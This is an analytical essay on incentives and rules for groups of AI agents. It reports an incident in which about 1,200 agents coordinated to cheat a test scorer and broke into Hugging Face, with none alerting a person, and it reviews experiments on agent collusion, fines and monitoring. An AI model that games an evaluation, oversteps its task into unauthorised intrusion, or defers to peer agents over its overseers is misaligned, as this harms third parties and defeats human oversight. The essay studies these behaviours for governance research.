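In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened instead. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

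Some of the tasks had no solution. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, carried out assignments from a few coordinators and developed customs for vetoing one another's plans. Much of the work was an attempt to cheat on the test. On 11 July, hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. A total of about 700 agents took part.

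Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. It would have accepted them, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone.

The agents therefore treated Hugging Face as knaves would, pursuing a score rather than trying to do damage. But many behaved like knights towards one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. One agent hesitated to do this until another reminded it of its promise and told it that the results would save hundreds. Hume's party politician is similarly unselfish towards his own side and dangerous to everyone else.

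OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the published report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

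### Did the group make its members worse?

Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found only three to six that had considered alerting a person, and none that had tried. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

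The group could also restrain its members. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would have meant manipulating an outsider, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had found the login details that helped start the attack.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined in, but probably not many of them refused. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began quickly took part, so at most 53 of the 500 belonged to this group. Most of the others probably had little opportunity to join, since agents came and went as their runs started and ended. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright.

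The agents may have behaved so uniformly because they influenced one another. They may also have shared a disposition, since about 95 percent of the attackers ran the same internal OpenAI model. Törnberg favours the group explanation and writes that the agents' coordination gave rise to their shared objectives. However, many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered the board.

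OpenAI's findings support both explanations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents adopted goals from one another. But OpenAI also found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, and it believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in teamwork. Its technical report describes an earlier case, in May, in which an agent in a training run used a login that a stranger had left exposed online to look on Hugging Face for a missing file it needed. OpenAI mentions no other agent that encouraged it.

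The agents' stated reasons had more to do with the score than with loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

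The agents on the board also faced unusually hard tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though that set made up only 22 percent of the test. Comparing the 1,200 agents on the board with the tens of thousands that never found it would therefore confuse the effect of being in a group with the effect of having a harder task.

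A fair comparison would give similar agents the same impossible tasks. Some would work alone, some would work alone but receive the group's discoveries as plain notes, and some would be able to exchange messages. If the agents with notes attacked as readily as those exchanging messages, interaction with other agents would not be the cause. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn even from its own researchers.

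The notes matter in this design because sharing discoveries can make a group more dangerous without making any member worse. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a company's systems, and that every agent would use one if it had it. If they work separately, about two of them get in. If they share what they find, all 1,000 get in as soon as one succeeds, and the probability of that is

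1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

Hume distrusted groups because of how they affect their members' motives or combine their votes. AI agents in a group can also pool what they know, which is a further reason to distrust the group, even if most of its members would never have found a way into a system on their own.

### A majority of copies

Hume's argument about majorities works differently when the members are copies. Suppose 101 AI agents decide by majority vote, and each has a 0.3 probability of being a knave. If their dispositions are independent, about 30 will be knaves on average, but controlling the vote takes 51. The probability of at least 51 knaves is about 0.000013, or 1 in 77,000.

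Now suppose all 101 members are copies of one model and share one disposition, which has a 0.3 probability of being knavish. Either every member is a knave or none is, so the probability of a knavish majority is 0.3. The average number of knaves is still about 30, but knaves are more than 20,000 times as likely to control the vote.

Most real bodies would fall between these cases. In the table, the 101 members are divided as evenly as possible among several models, on the assumption that all copies of a model share its disposition and that the models are independent of one another.

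| Different models among the 101 members | Knavish majority if each model is a knave with probability 0.3 | Knavish majority if the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 98% |

The chance of a knavish majority depends on the number of models, not the number of agents. A body of 1,001 members drawn equally from five models would still have a knavish majority 16 percent of the time. Because voting exaggerates whichever motive is more common, using more models helps only if knaves are in the minority. Otherwise, using copies of a single model is safer.

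Copies of a model can act differently if their prompts or the messages they have read differ. The veto in July came from one agent in a group in which nearly every agent ran the same model. But models from different companies may share faults, since developers train them on much of the same text. Törnberg warns that agreement among nominally separate agents may therefore be weak evidence that they are right.

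This affects any safeguard that relies on several agents to catch what one would miss. Suppose a marketplace carries out a large transfer only if five reviewing agents approve it, and a fraudulent transfer gets through only if all five are knaves. If each reviewer is independently a knave with probability 0.3, the probability that all five are knaves is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If the five are copies of one agent, the probability is 0.3, so the last four reviews add no protection.

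The investigation of the July incident had a weakness of this kind. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the attackers had also run on this model. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it didn't make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any.

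### Experiments with groups

In experiments, AI models sometimes behave worse in groups and sometimes better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) cites work by Keshmirian and colleagues in which group deliberation made language models more likely to endorse direct harm. This is close to Hume's claim, though the models themselves would not have been harmed. In Li, Jia and Zhao's simulated city, a message board made some models behave better and others worse.

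Rehm's own experiment tested whether groups do better when they can make their own laws. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each had to catch seven units per round to stay in the game. After each round, the remaining fish doubled in number, up to the most the lake could support. In half the groups, the agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and enact them by majority vote. A law might limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The other groups could talk but couldn't make laws. Rehm used eight models from four companies and ran each version of the game 40 times.

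When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 groups with laws completed the game without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 without. If laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 percent, so the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't compare groups with lone agents.

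Laws made almost no difference when the lake could not feed five agents. Only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and no group without laws did. Agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live, but the majority nearly always voted against it. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, every proposed expulsion took effect and 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, although this improvement could be due to chance.

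Majority voting here protected members whom a single ruler would have expelled, whereas Hume might have expected it to make the group harsher. Self-interest explains part of the agents' reluctance to expel members. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion laws 85 percent of the time when they would remove another agent, and 3 percent when they would remove Qwen itself.

The way Rehm presented a law could matter more than who was voting, whereas Hume treated a vote as a sum of the members' motives. Rehm put the same expulsion law to the models many times, varying only when it would take effect and what the ballot showed. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named a member who would have to leave at once. It passed 55 percent of the time when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion was due only in some later crisis. Showing the voters the law's full code did not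 close the gap.

Appeals to the group had a large effect too. On another fixed ballot, one sentence of framing could raise the models' approval of their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. Sentences about duty to the community made them much more willing to remove themselves, but had far less effect on their willingness to remove someone else. In July, agents used similar appeals to persuade others to give up their own runs. Whoever writes the ballot, or the messages members read before voting, may therefore influence a body of AI agents as much as whoever chooses its members.

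## How well do rules that assume self-interest work on AI agents?

A designer who follows Hume and fines cheaters assumes that they care about the fine. This is usually a safe assumption about people, but an AI agent may not even know that the fine exists. A penalty can change what an agent does only if the agent has something to lose, lasts long enough to lose it, and considers the loss when it chooses what to do.

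Suppose a seller's agent can earn an extra $100 on a deal by misdescribing the goods, and the marketplace catches one lie in ten. Pierucci and colleagues give a general condition for deterrence, which in simpler notation is

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the probability that breaking the rule leads to a penalty, *S* is the loss from the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. In this case the penalty has to be at least $1,000.

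A fine of that size may not deter anyone if the operator can abandon the agent's account and open another for $50 instead of paying. *S* is then only $50, and the expected loss from a lie is $5. The marketplace could solve this by requiring a $1,000 deposit. But a deposit has no effect on an agent whose instructions mention only sales. Its operator may notice the lost deposit and rewrite the instructions, though the agent may have told many more lies by then. Agents can also go where there are no penalties, as some reasoning models did when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered them a group without sanctions.

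### Kolt's doubts about punishing AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of keeping people honest when they act for others will work on AI agents. Kolt, a law professor, starts from agency law, which governs brokers, company directors and others who act on someone's behalf. These people have incentives to serve the person they act for, who can also monitor them and punish disloyalty.

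Incentives work on a company director because the director wants money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could build an agent that cares about its own money, but its interests would then conflict with its operator's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents' failures often come from incompetence. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy because it has never handled such a case before, it has no bad motive for an incentive to correct.

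Monitoring is difficult because AI agents may work too fast, and in too many places at once, for people to follow. Some of their work is also hard to judge, such as the business decisions in running an online shop. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Kolt does see one advantage over monitoring people, because developers can design AI agents to record everything they do.

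Punishment looks even harder, because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. An operator can shut an agent down, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it. An agent that did value its freedom might also resist being shut down.

One reply is that the penalty can fall on the people behind the agent. Kolt's notes cite two versions of this idea. Lawrence Solum observed in 1992 that corporations raise a similar problem, yet the law still fines them. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that companies that produce AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents to take reputational damage into account. Kolt makes liability one of the principles of his own proposals.

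This reply also weakens the point about incompetence, because an operator who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test it more carefully. But it works only if the marketplace can identify the operator and collect the money, and if the operator can then change how the agent behaves. An operator might pay the fine and add an instruction to the prompt, but the agent may ignore it. Experiments can test this last step by giving an agent a payoff to pursue and checking whether its behavior changes when a rule changes the payoff.

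### Four dilemmas without any rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several rules that should lead even knaves to cooperate. They told every model to maximise its own points. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models are knaves by nature, but it does test whether rules for knaves work on agents with selfish instructions. The models played four social dilemmas:

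- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- **Public goods game:** Three players have one point each and the multiplier is 1.5, so a contributed point returns 0.5 to its owner.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both down to 2.
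- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to put in more money, while a partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor puts in more and the partner shares, and both get 4 if neither does. A partner who keeps the proceeds of the larger investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When they played each game once, with no added rules, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80 percent of the time.

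Unlike in the earlier experiments, models without reasoning defected as readily as those with it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on examples of reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that these models were told to maximise points, whereas the earlier experiments, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Li and Shirado, set no goal.

### How a rule can make cooperation pay

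Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rule to the games, one at a time. None forbids defection or brings in points from outside the game. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each gives a knave a reason to cooperate.

Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, so on average four more rounds follow. Suppose a knave's partner will cooperate until someone defects and then never cooperate again. If the knave keeps cooperating, it expects 2 points now and 8 later, for a total of 10. If it defects, it gets 3 now and expects only 4 later, for a total of 7.

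Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in the last three. If a knave defects in one round, its next partner may defect against it, so the same reasoning can apply. But a player who punishes a cheat also gets a defection on its record. Later partners can tell punishment from cheating only if they know who the player's opponent was and what that opponent had done before. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions, one showing only the partner's own past games and the other also showing those of its past partners.

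Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a program whose plan is public. Suppose the program cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a knave gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner doesn't delegate, the program defects for the knave, as the knave would have done anyway. A knave therefore never does worse by delegating.

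A contract transfers points between the players according to what they do. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each ends with 2. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, gives up 2 and ends with 1, while the cooperator ends with 2. A knave therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. This works like the fine in the public goods game, except that the players agree on the transfer and one of them receives it.

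The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and all the players voted on the proposals. Players could then decline to delegate to the winning mediator or reject the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these rules. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating alone with partners who always defect, or by accepting a contract that everyone else rejects. A designer therefore can't tell from the theory which outcome to expect.

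### Which rules worked?

The table shows the models' average earnings under each rule, on a scale from 0 percent (what they would have earned if everyone had defected) to 100 percent (if everyone had cooperated).

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
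| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediation worked best, particularly for the more capable models. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 86 percent of the possible gain, while GPT-4o earned 24 percent. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, but then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. A knave-proof rule assumes that a knave can identify its own interest and act on it, which GPT-4o didn't always do.

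Voting helped make up for weaker models, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But contracts could hurt a cooperative player. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. The figure varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which became less of a problem as GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became rarer.

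Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. Average earnings fell from 59 percent of the possible gain to 32 percent. They fell further, to 23 percent, when players saw longer records, which should have helped them recognise justified punishment. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This is discouraging for a marketplace where agents seldom meet twice, because published records of past conduct are among the easiest safeguards to set up.

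The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish, as the theory predicts, but their choices did not always follow the incentives. Lowering the chance of another round of the prisoner's dilemma from 90 to 70 percent made a good reputation less valuable, so a knave should have cooperated less. Yet average earnings under the simpler reputation rule rose from 1.32 to 1.54 points. Under plain repetition, the change made little difference. The models may have recognised a situation in which players usually cooperate, and cooperated without working out what it was worth to them.

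Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if operators kept switching to the models that earned most. With no added rule, earnings fell to 2 percent of the possible gain. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they rose to 99 or 100 percent as operators stopped using the models that handled the rules badly. They could not make this calculation for reputation. The result suggests that competition can strengthen a well-designed rule rather than weaken it, but the calculation limited operators to six existing models, and an operator could build a new one to exploit a loophole.

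### Fines in a simulated market

*CoopEval* rewards agents for cooperating, whereas Pierucci and colleagues tested whether fines could stop rival sellers from cooperating at their customers' expense. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They followed an experiment in which Lin and colleagues found that AI agents running two firms tended to divide the market, each taking one of the two products.

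Suppose two firms can each make two products. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it that the two firms sell. If they compete, both prices settle at about $63 and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each firm makes only the product that it can make more cheaply, it can sell 30 units at $70 and earn $900. Dividing the market therefore gives each firm about $178 more a round at its customers' expense.

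Pierucci and colleagues told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw what both firms had done in earlier rounds and kept notes. Each pair played under one of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices, and warned the agents that their conduct might be monitored. In the third, a program enforced penalties.

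The penalties followed a "governance graph", a public, machine-readable list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then to fines, and then to a temporary suspension. A monitoring program that did not use a language model checked for signs of collusion, such as a firm specializing in one product. A second program imposed the sanctions, but it could make only the moves in the graph and had to record each one. Fines rose from 35 percent of a round's profit to 75 percent and then 100 percent. A firm that returned to competitive behavior for two rounds earned a credit that could lower its fine, and it could regain good standing.

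In the example above, a 35 percent fine on a profit of $900 is $315. By the condition for deterrence, this fine removes the gain from dividing the market if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56 percent of rounds. A 75 percent fine is $675 and lowers that threshold to 26 percent. A 100 percent fine lowers the threshold to 20 percent.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran each set of conditions 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and dominated their products compared with the competitive equilibrium.

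| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the score for all six pairings. The written ban did little overall, and its effect depended on the model. It cut the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

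The agents apparently learned mainly from being penalized, some of them slowly, rather than working out in advance that collusion wouldn't pay. If they had calculated perfectly, a sufficient fine would have stopped them from colluding at all, and nobody would have had to pay it. But over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended firms 12 times. By round 25, one firm running on GPT-5 Mini was losing all its profits to fines and still had not had a competitive round.

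It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, the penalty system sent each firm a notice of its status and advised it to diversify across products. The written ban also told firms not to specialise, but it gave them no updates on their status. Another group could have received the same notices without being fined. If its scores had fallen just as far, the notices would have been enough without the fines.

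The score can miss collusion. Suppose each firm in the example makes 15 units of each product. The price stays at $70 and each firm earns $750, which is $28 more than it would earn by competing. Their collusion score would be zero because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The monitor might still catch them through another of its signals, that the firms' output stays unusually similar. The fall in profits suggests that firms competed harder under the penalties, though the fines may account for part of it.

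### Is it surer to change payoffs than motives?

Much like Hume, Pierucci and colleagues would rather make good conduct profitable than depend on agents to value it. In a companion paper on the theory, they argue that training can't be relied on to give a model the motives its developer intended. They cite an experiment in which an AI system was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay at the far right. When the experimenters moved it, the system still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the far right, as it had learned to do.

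Such a fault may not show up in testing, but anyone can read a public list of rules and check how an official or a program applied them. The same rules can also govern agents from many developers without requiring any of them to reveal how their models work. Pierucci and colleagues still want developers to train models carefully, and they present their institution as an addition to that training.

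This is a good argument for not relying on motives alone. But payoffs aren't necessarily more reliable, because a payoff works only on an agent that cares about it. A fine would probably have done little to deter the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which wanted information about how a test's scorer worked.

The market experiment avoids this difficulty by telling the agents to maximise profit and then deducting fines from it. *CoopEval* does the same with points. Both experiments provide evidence that rules for knaves can work on agents that pursue the payoff the rules control, but neither shows that deployed agents will pursue it. The market experiment also compared penalties with a written ban, not with training. The ban appeared in a prompt that also told the agent to maximise profit, so the comparison shows that penalties worked better than a written instruction that conflicted with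 the agent's goal.

The simulated market was also unusually easy to govern, because it had only two firms and the monitor could see everything they produced. Much of the work agents do can't be measured so simply. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside the fixed thresholds. They also want to test larger groups and firms that can talk to one another.

Enforcement would also be harder outside the simulation. In the simulation, each fine was deducted directly from the firm's profit, and the agent read about it in its next prompt. Outside it, the bill might go to an operator, who could dispute it or decide not to tell the agent. A firm could also escape its fines by reopening under another name, which was impossible in the simulation.

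## What can such rules not secure?

The monitor in the simulated market could see every unit the two firms produced, but much of what AI agents do for one another is harder to check. Suppose two firms' agents agree to each write half of a piece of software. An agent can write its half carefully, write it hastily, or deliver nothing and still use the other's half.

Without a rule, two knaves deliver nothing, because each scores highest that way whatever the other does. If only one agent delivers, the other earns 18 points, more than it could earn by working, and the one that delivered makes a loss of at least 6. If neither delivers, both get 0.

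The firms then agree on a fine of 20 points for failing to deliver. Delivering is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so each agent only has to decide how carefully to work. The table shows what the two agents earn, with the agent in the left-hand column listed first.

| | Other agent careful | Other agent hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 12, 12 | 9, 14 |
| **Hasty** | 14, 9 | 8, 8 |

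The total is highest, at 24, when both agents work carefully. Knaves won't keep to this, because an agent with a careful partner gains 2 by being hasty. But if its partner is hasty, a knave does better to be careful, since software with two poor halves is worth little. So in equilibrium, one agent is careful and the other is hasty, for a total of 23. If the agents can't settle which of them gets to be hasty, they may each choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each is careful a third of the time, and the total averages 20.

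A larger fine would not help. The firms can see whether code arrived but not how much care went into it, so the fine is the same for careful and hasty work, and an agent still gains 2 points by rushing. Its partner loses 3, so an agent that values its partner's points more than two-thirds as much as its own will work carefully. Two such knights reach 24 points with no further rule.

The firms' agreement is an incomplete contract, like the employment contracts that Bowles described. Contracts have gaps for several reasons. A firm may know that its partner's code was careless but be unable to prove it. Some situations are too unlikely to be worth a clause, or too complicated to describe. Enforcing a clause may cost more than it saves. The parties also sometimes leave a term vague on purpose. The contracts in *CoopEval* had none of these problems, because they could depend on everything a player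 did.

### The cooperation gap

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that gaps like these limit what rules can achieve. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result.

In the model, the designer can see only which group of states the world is in, not the exact state, and must apply one rule to the whole group. A group is "incontractible" if no single combination of acts is best in all of its states.

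Suppose that half of the modules an agent writes are risky and half are simple. Checking a risky module costs the agent 4 points and saves its partner 10. Checking a simple one costs 2 and saves nothing. The agent knows which modules are risky, but the rule can't be based on that information, so the payment per check has to be the same for both kinds. If the partner pays 5 points per check, the agent checks every module. If the partner pays 3, the agent checks only the simple ones, which saves the partner nothing. If the partner pays 1, the agent checks none.

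The best rule therefore has the agent check every module. The payment only moves points from one agent to the other, so the two together gain 6 on each risky module and lose 2 on each simple one, an average gain of 2. Checking only the risky modules would gain 3 on average. The missing point is the cooperation gap, which Huang and colleagues define as the average, over all states, of

highest possible total − highest total that self-interested agents reach in equilibrium.

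Their prosocial agents each maximise

own payoff + λ × total payoff,

where a λ of zero describes a knave. An agent that checks a risky module without payment loses 4 and raises the total by 6, so it checks if λ is greater than two-thirds. It never checks a simple module, because that would lower both its own payoff and the total. In the software table, working carefully costs the agent 2 and raises the total by only 1, so λ has to be greater than 2.

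The prosocial agent does better than any payment could because it knows which modules are risky and has a reason to act on that. An agent that meant well but couldn't tell the modules apart would do no better than the rule.

### How much does the theorem prove?

Huang and colleagues prove that the cooperation gap is greater than zero under every rule available to the designer. The proof is sound, but its main assumption already contains most of the result. They assume that under every rule there are some states in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium for self-interested agents. In those states even the best equilibrium falls short of the highest possible total, so the average does too.

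The more useful results are in the appendix, which gives two conditions under which the assumption holds. In the first, a defection leaves the same evidence as the best act, as haste does in the software example, so any fine or reward that depends on the evidence is the same for both acts and doesn't affect the choice between them. In the second, the designer can prove the defection but cannot punish it enough to outweigh the temptation. This happens, for example, when an operator would rather abandon a $50 account than pay a $1,000 fine.

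Both conditions are plausible for AI agents, though neither always holds. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if the designer can see everything relevant or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They wrote in the abstract of their May preprint that "no realistic mechanism" could remove the loss. The version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has "no common mechanism" instead.

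Economists have disagreed about how much harm gaps in contracts cause. Huang and colleagues cite Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued that people need not describe every future circumstance if they can foresee how much each might gain or lose and can commit not to renegotiate. They could then write the contract in terms of those gains and losses. Critics doubt that people can foresee this much or keep such a commitment. A designer can also narrow the gaps by collecting better evidence. For software, this might mean testing the code automatically or holding back part of the payment until users have had time to find faults.

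Huang and colleagues also claim that the gap stays above one fixed positive number for all rules. This doesn't follow from the gap being positive under each rule, since there are infinitely many rules and their gaps might shrink towards zero. The appendix supplies the missing step. Let γ be the smallest amount by which any inefficient outcome falls short in any state, and *p* the probability of the least likely state. Under any rule, the agents fall short in at least one state. That state has a probability of at least *p*, and they lose at least γ in it, so the gap is at least

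*p* × γ.

In the example with the modules, *p* is one half and γ is 2, so the minimum is 1, the same as the gap found above. The argument assumes that there are finitely many states and acts and that the agents do not randomise. Agents who randomised and chose a bad act only once in a million times could lose far less than γ. The theorem shows that some loss must remain under these assumptions, but the loss may be too small to matter. If only one module in a thousand were simple, the minimum would be 0.002 points per module.

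Under the corresponding result for prosocial agents, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium if λ is high enough, but there may be other equilibria. Suppose two perfect knights each choose between an old and a new file format. They produce a total of 24 if both use the new one, 16 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If both are using the old format, neither can raise the total by switching alone. Huang and colleagues prove that with a high enough λ every agent would prefer the efficient outcome, but the agents still need some way to reach it together.

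Knights can therefore need institutions too. Huang is also a co-author of the poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, in which Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually well-aligned agents do not automatically form a cooperative society.

Huang and colleagues also prove that prosociality leaves every agent better off in a strict social dilemma, where each agent always does better by defecting. But the proof compares prosocial agents with knaves who have no rules. Under the delivery rule, a hasty agent with a careful partner earns 14 and would earn only 12 if both became knights, so its operator has a reason not to change it. Concern for others can also do harm in situations the theorem doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that altruism can make congestion worse when users choose among shared routes, because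 no route is cooperative in itself. AI agents that share servers could face the same problem.

### Contracts that cannot mention effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues had two copies of the same model play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They framed the games as stories, such as one in which two rival AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. The payoffs followed the same pattern as in the software example.

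Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated an unenforced agreement, and some negotiated a contract that a separate model turned into a computer program. The program could fine a player, move points between players or replace a player's choice, but it had no information about effort, and the players could not refer to effort in the contract. Huang and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no goal. The table shows how often the two players reached the highest possible total, averaged over the five models.

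| Contract | Told to be selfish | Given no goal | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforced contracts got selfish agents to cooperate 82 percent of the time, but often with low effort. When Huang and colleagues took effort out of the game, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Hidden effort therefore seems to account for most of the original difference, as the theory predicts.

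The figure of 38.9 percent makes the loss look larger than it was, because it counts only games that reached the exact optimum. In the software example, a careful agent and a hasty one would count as a failure even though they earn 23 of 24 possible points. In every prisoner's dilemma that Huang and colleagues built, a rule that secured only cooperation could also recover 23/24 of the difference between mutual defection and the best outcome. The selfish agents did much worse, earning 63 percent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. This was partly because some still defected and partly because both players in a pair sometimes put in low effort.

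The results for prosocial agents are close to circular. Huang and colleagues told these agents to maximise the total payoff, showed them the payoffs for every combination of choices, and measured how often they reached the highest total. The near-perfect scores show that current models can follow such an instruction. But prosociality was only added to the prompt, so the scores do not show that a developer could train it into a model firmly enough that an operator's instructions wouldn't override it.

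Agents with no goal seldom reached the best total without a contract, but with one they did so almost nine times in ten, and enforcement made no clear difference. The contract could not require high effort, yet the agents usually supplied it. They may have understood a promise to cooperate as a promise to do it properly.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) anticipated something like this. It argues that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply unwritten terms, and that researchers should try to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. The agents without a goal may already do this to some extent. But the sample prompt for an unenforced agreement also includes the instruction "Honor your commitment", so part of the improvement may come from agents following that instruction.

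In the stag hunt, a game in which a player does best to cooperate if the other player cooperates too, agents without a goal did better with unenforced agreements than with enforced ones. When effort was hidden, they reached the best total in 28.1 percent of games without a contract, 94.4 percent with an unenforced one and 82.4 percent with an enforced one. The fall under enforcement resembles crowding out, but the results varied widely between scenarios. Bad drafting could explain the fall equally well, because the models had to negotiate terms that a program could carry out.

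### Are models prosocial without being told?

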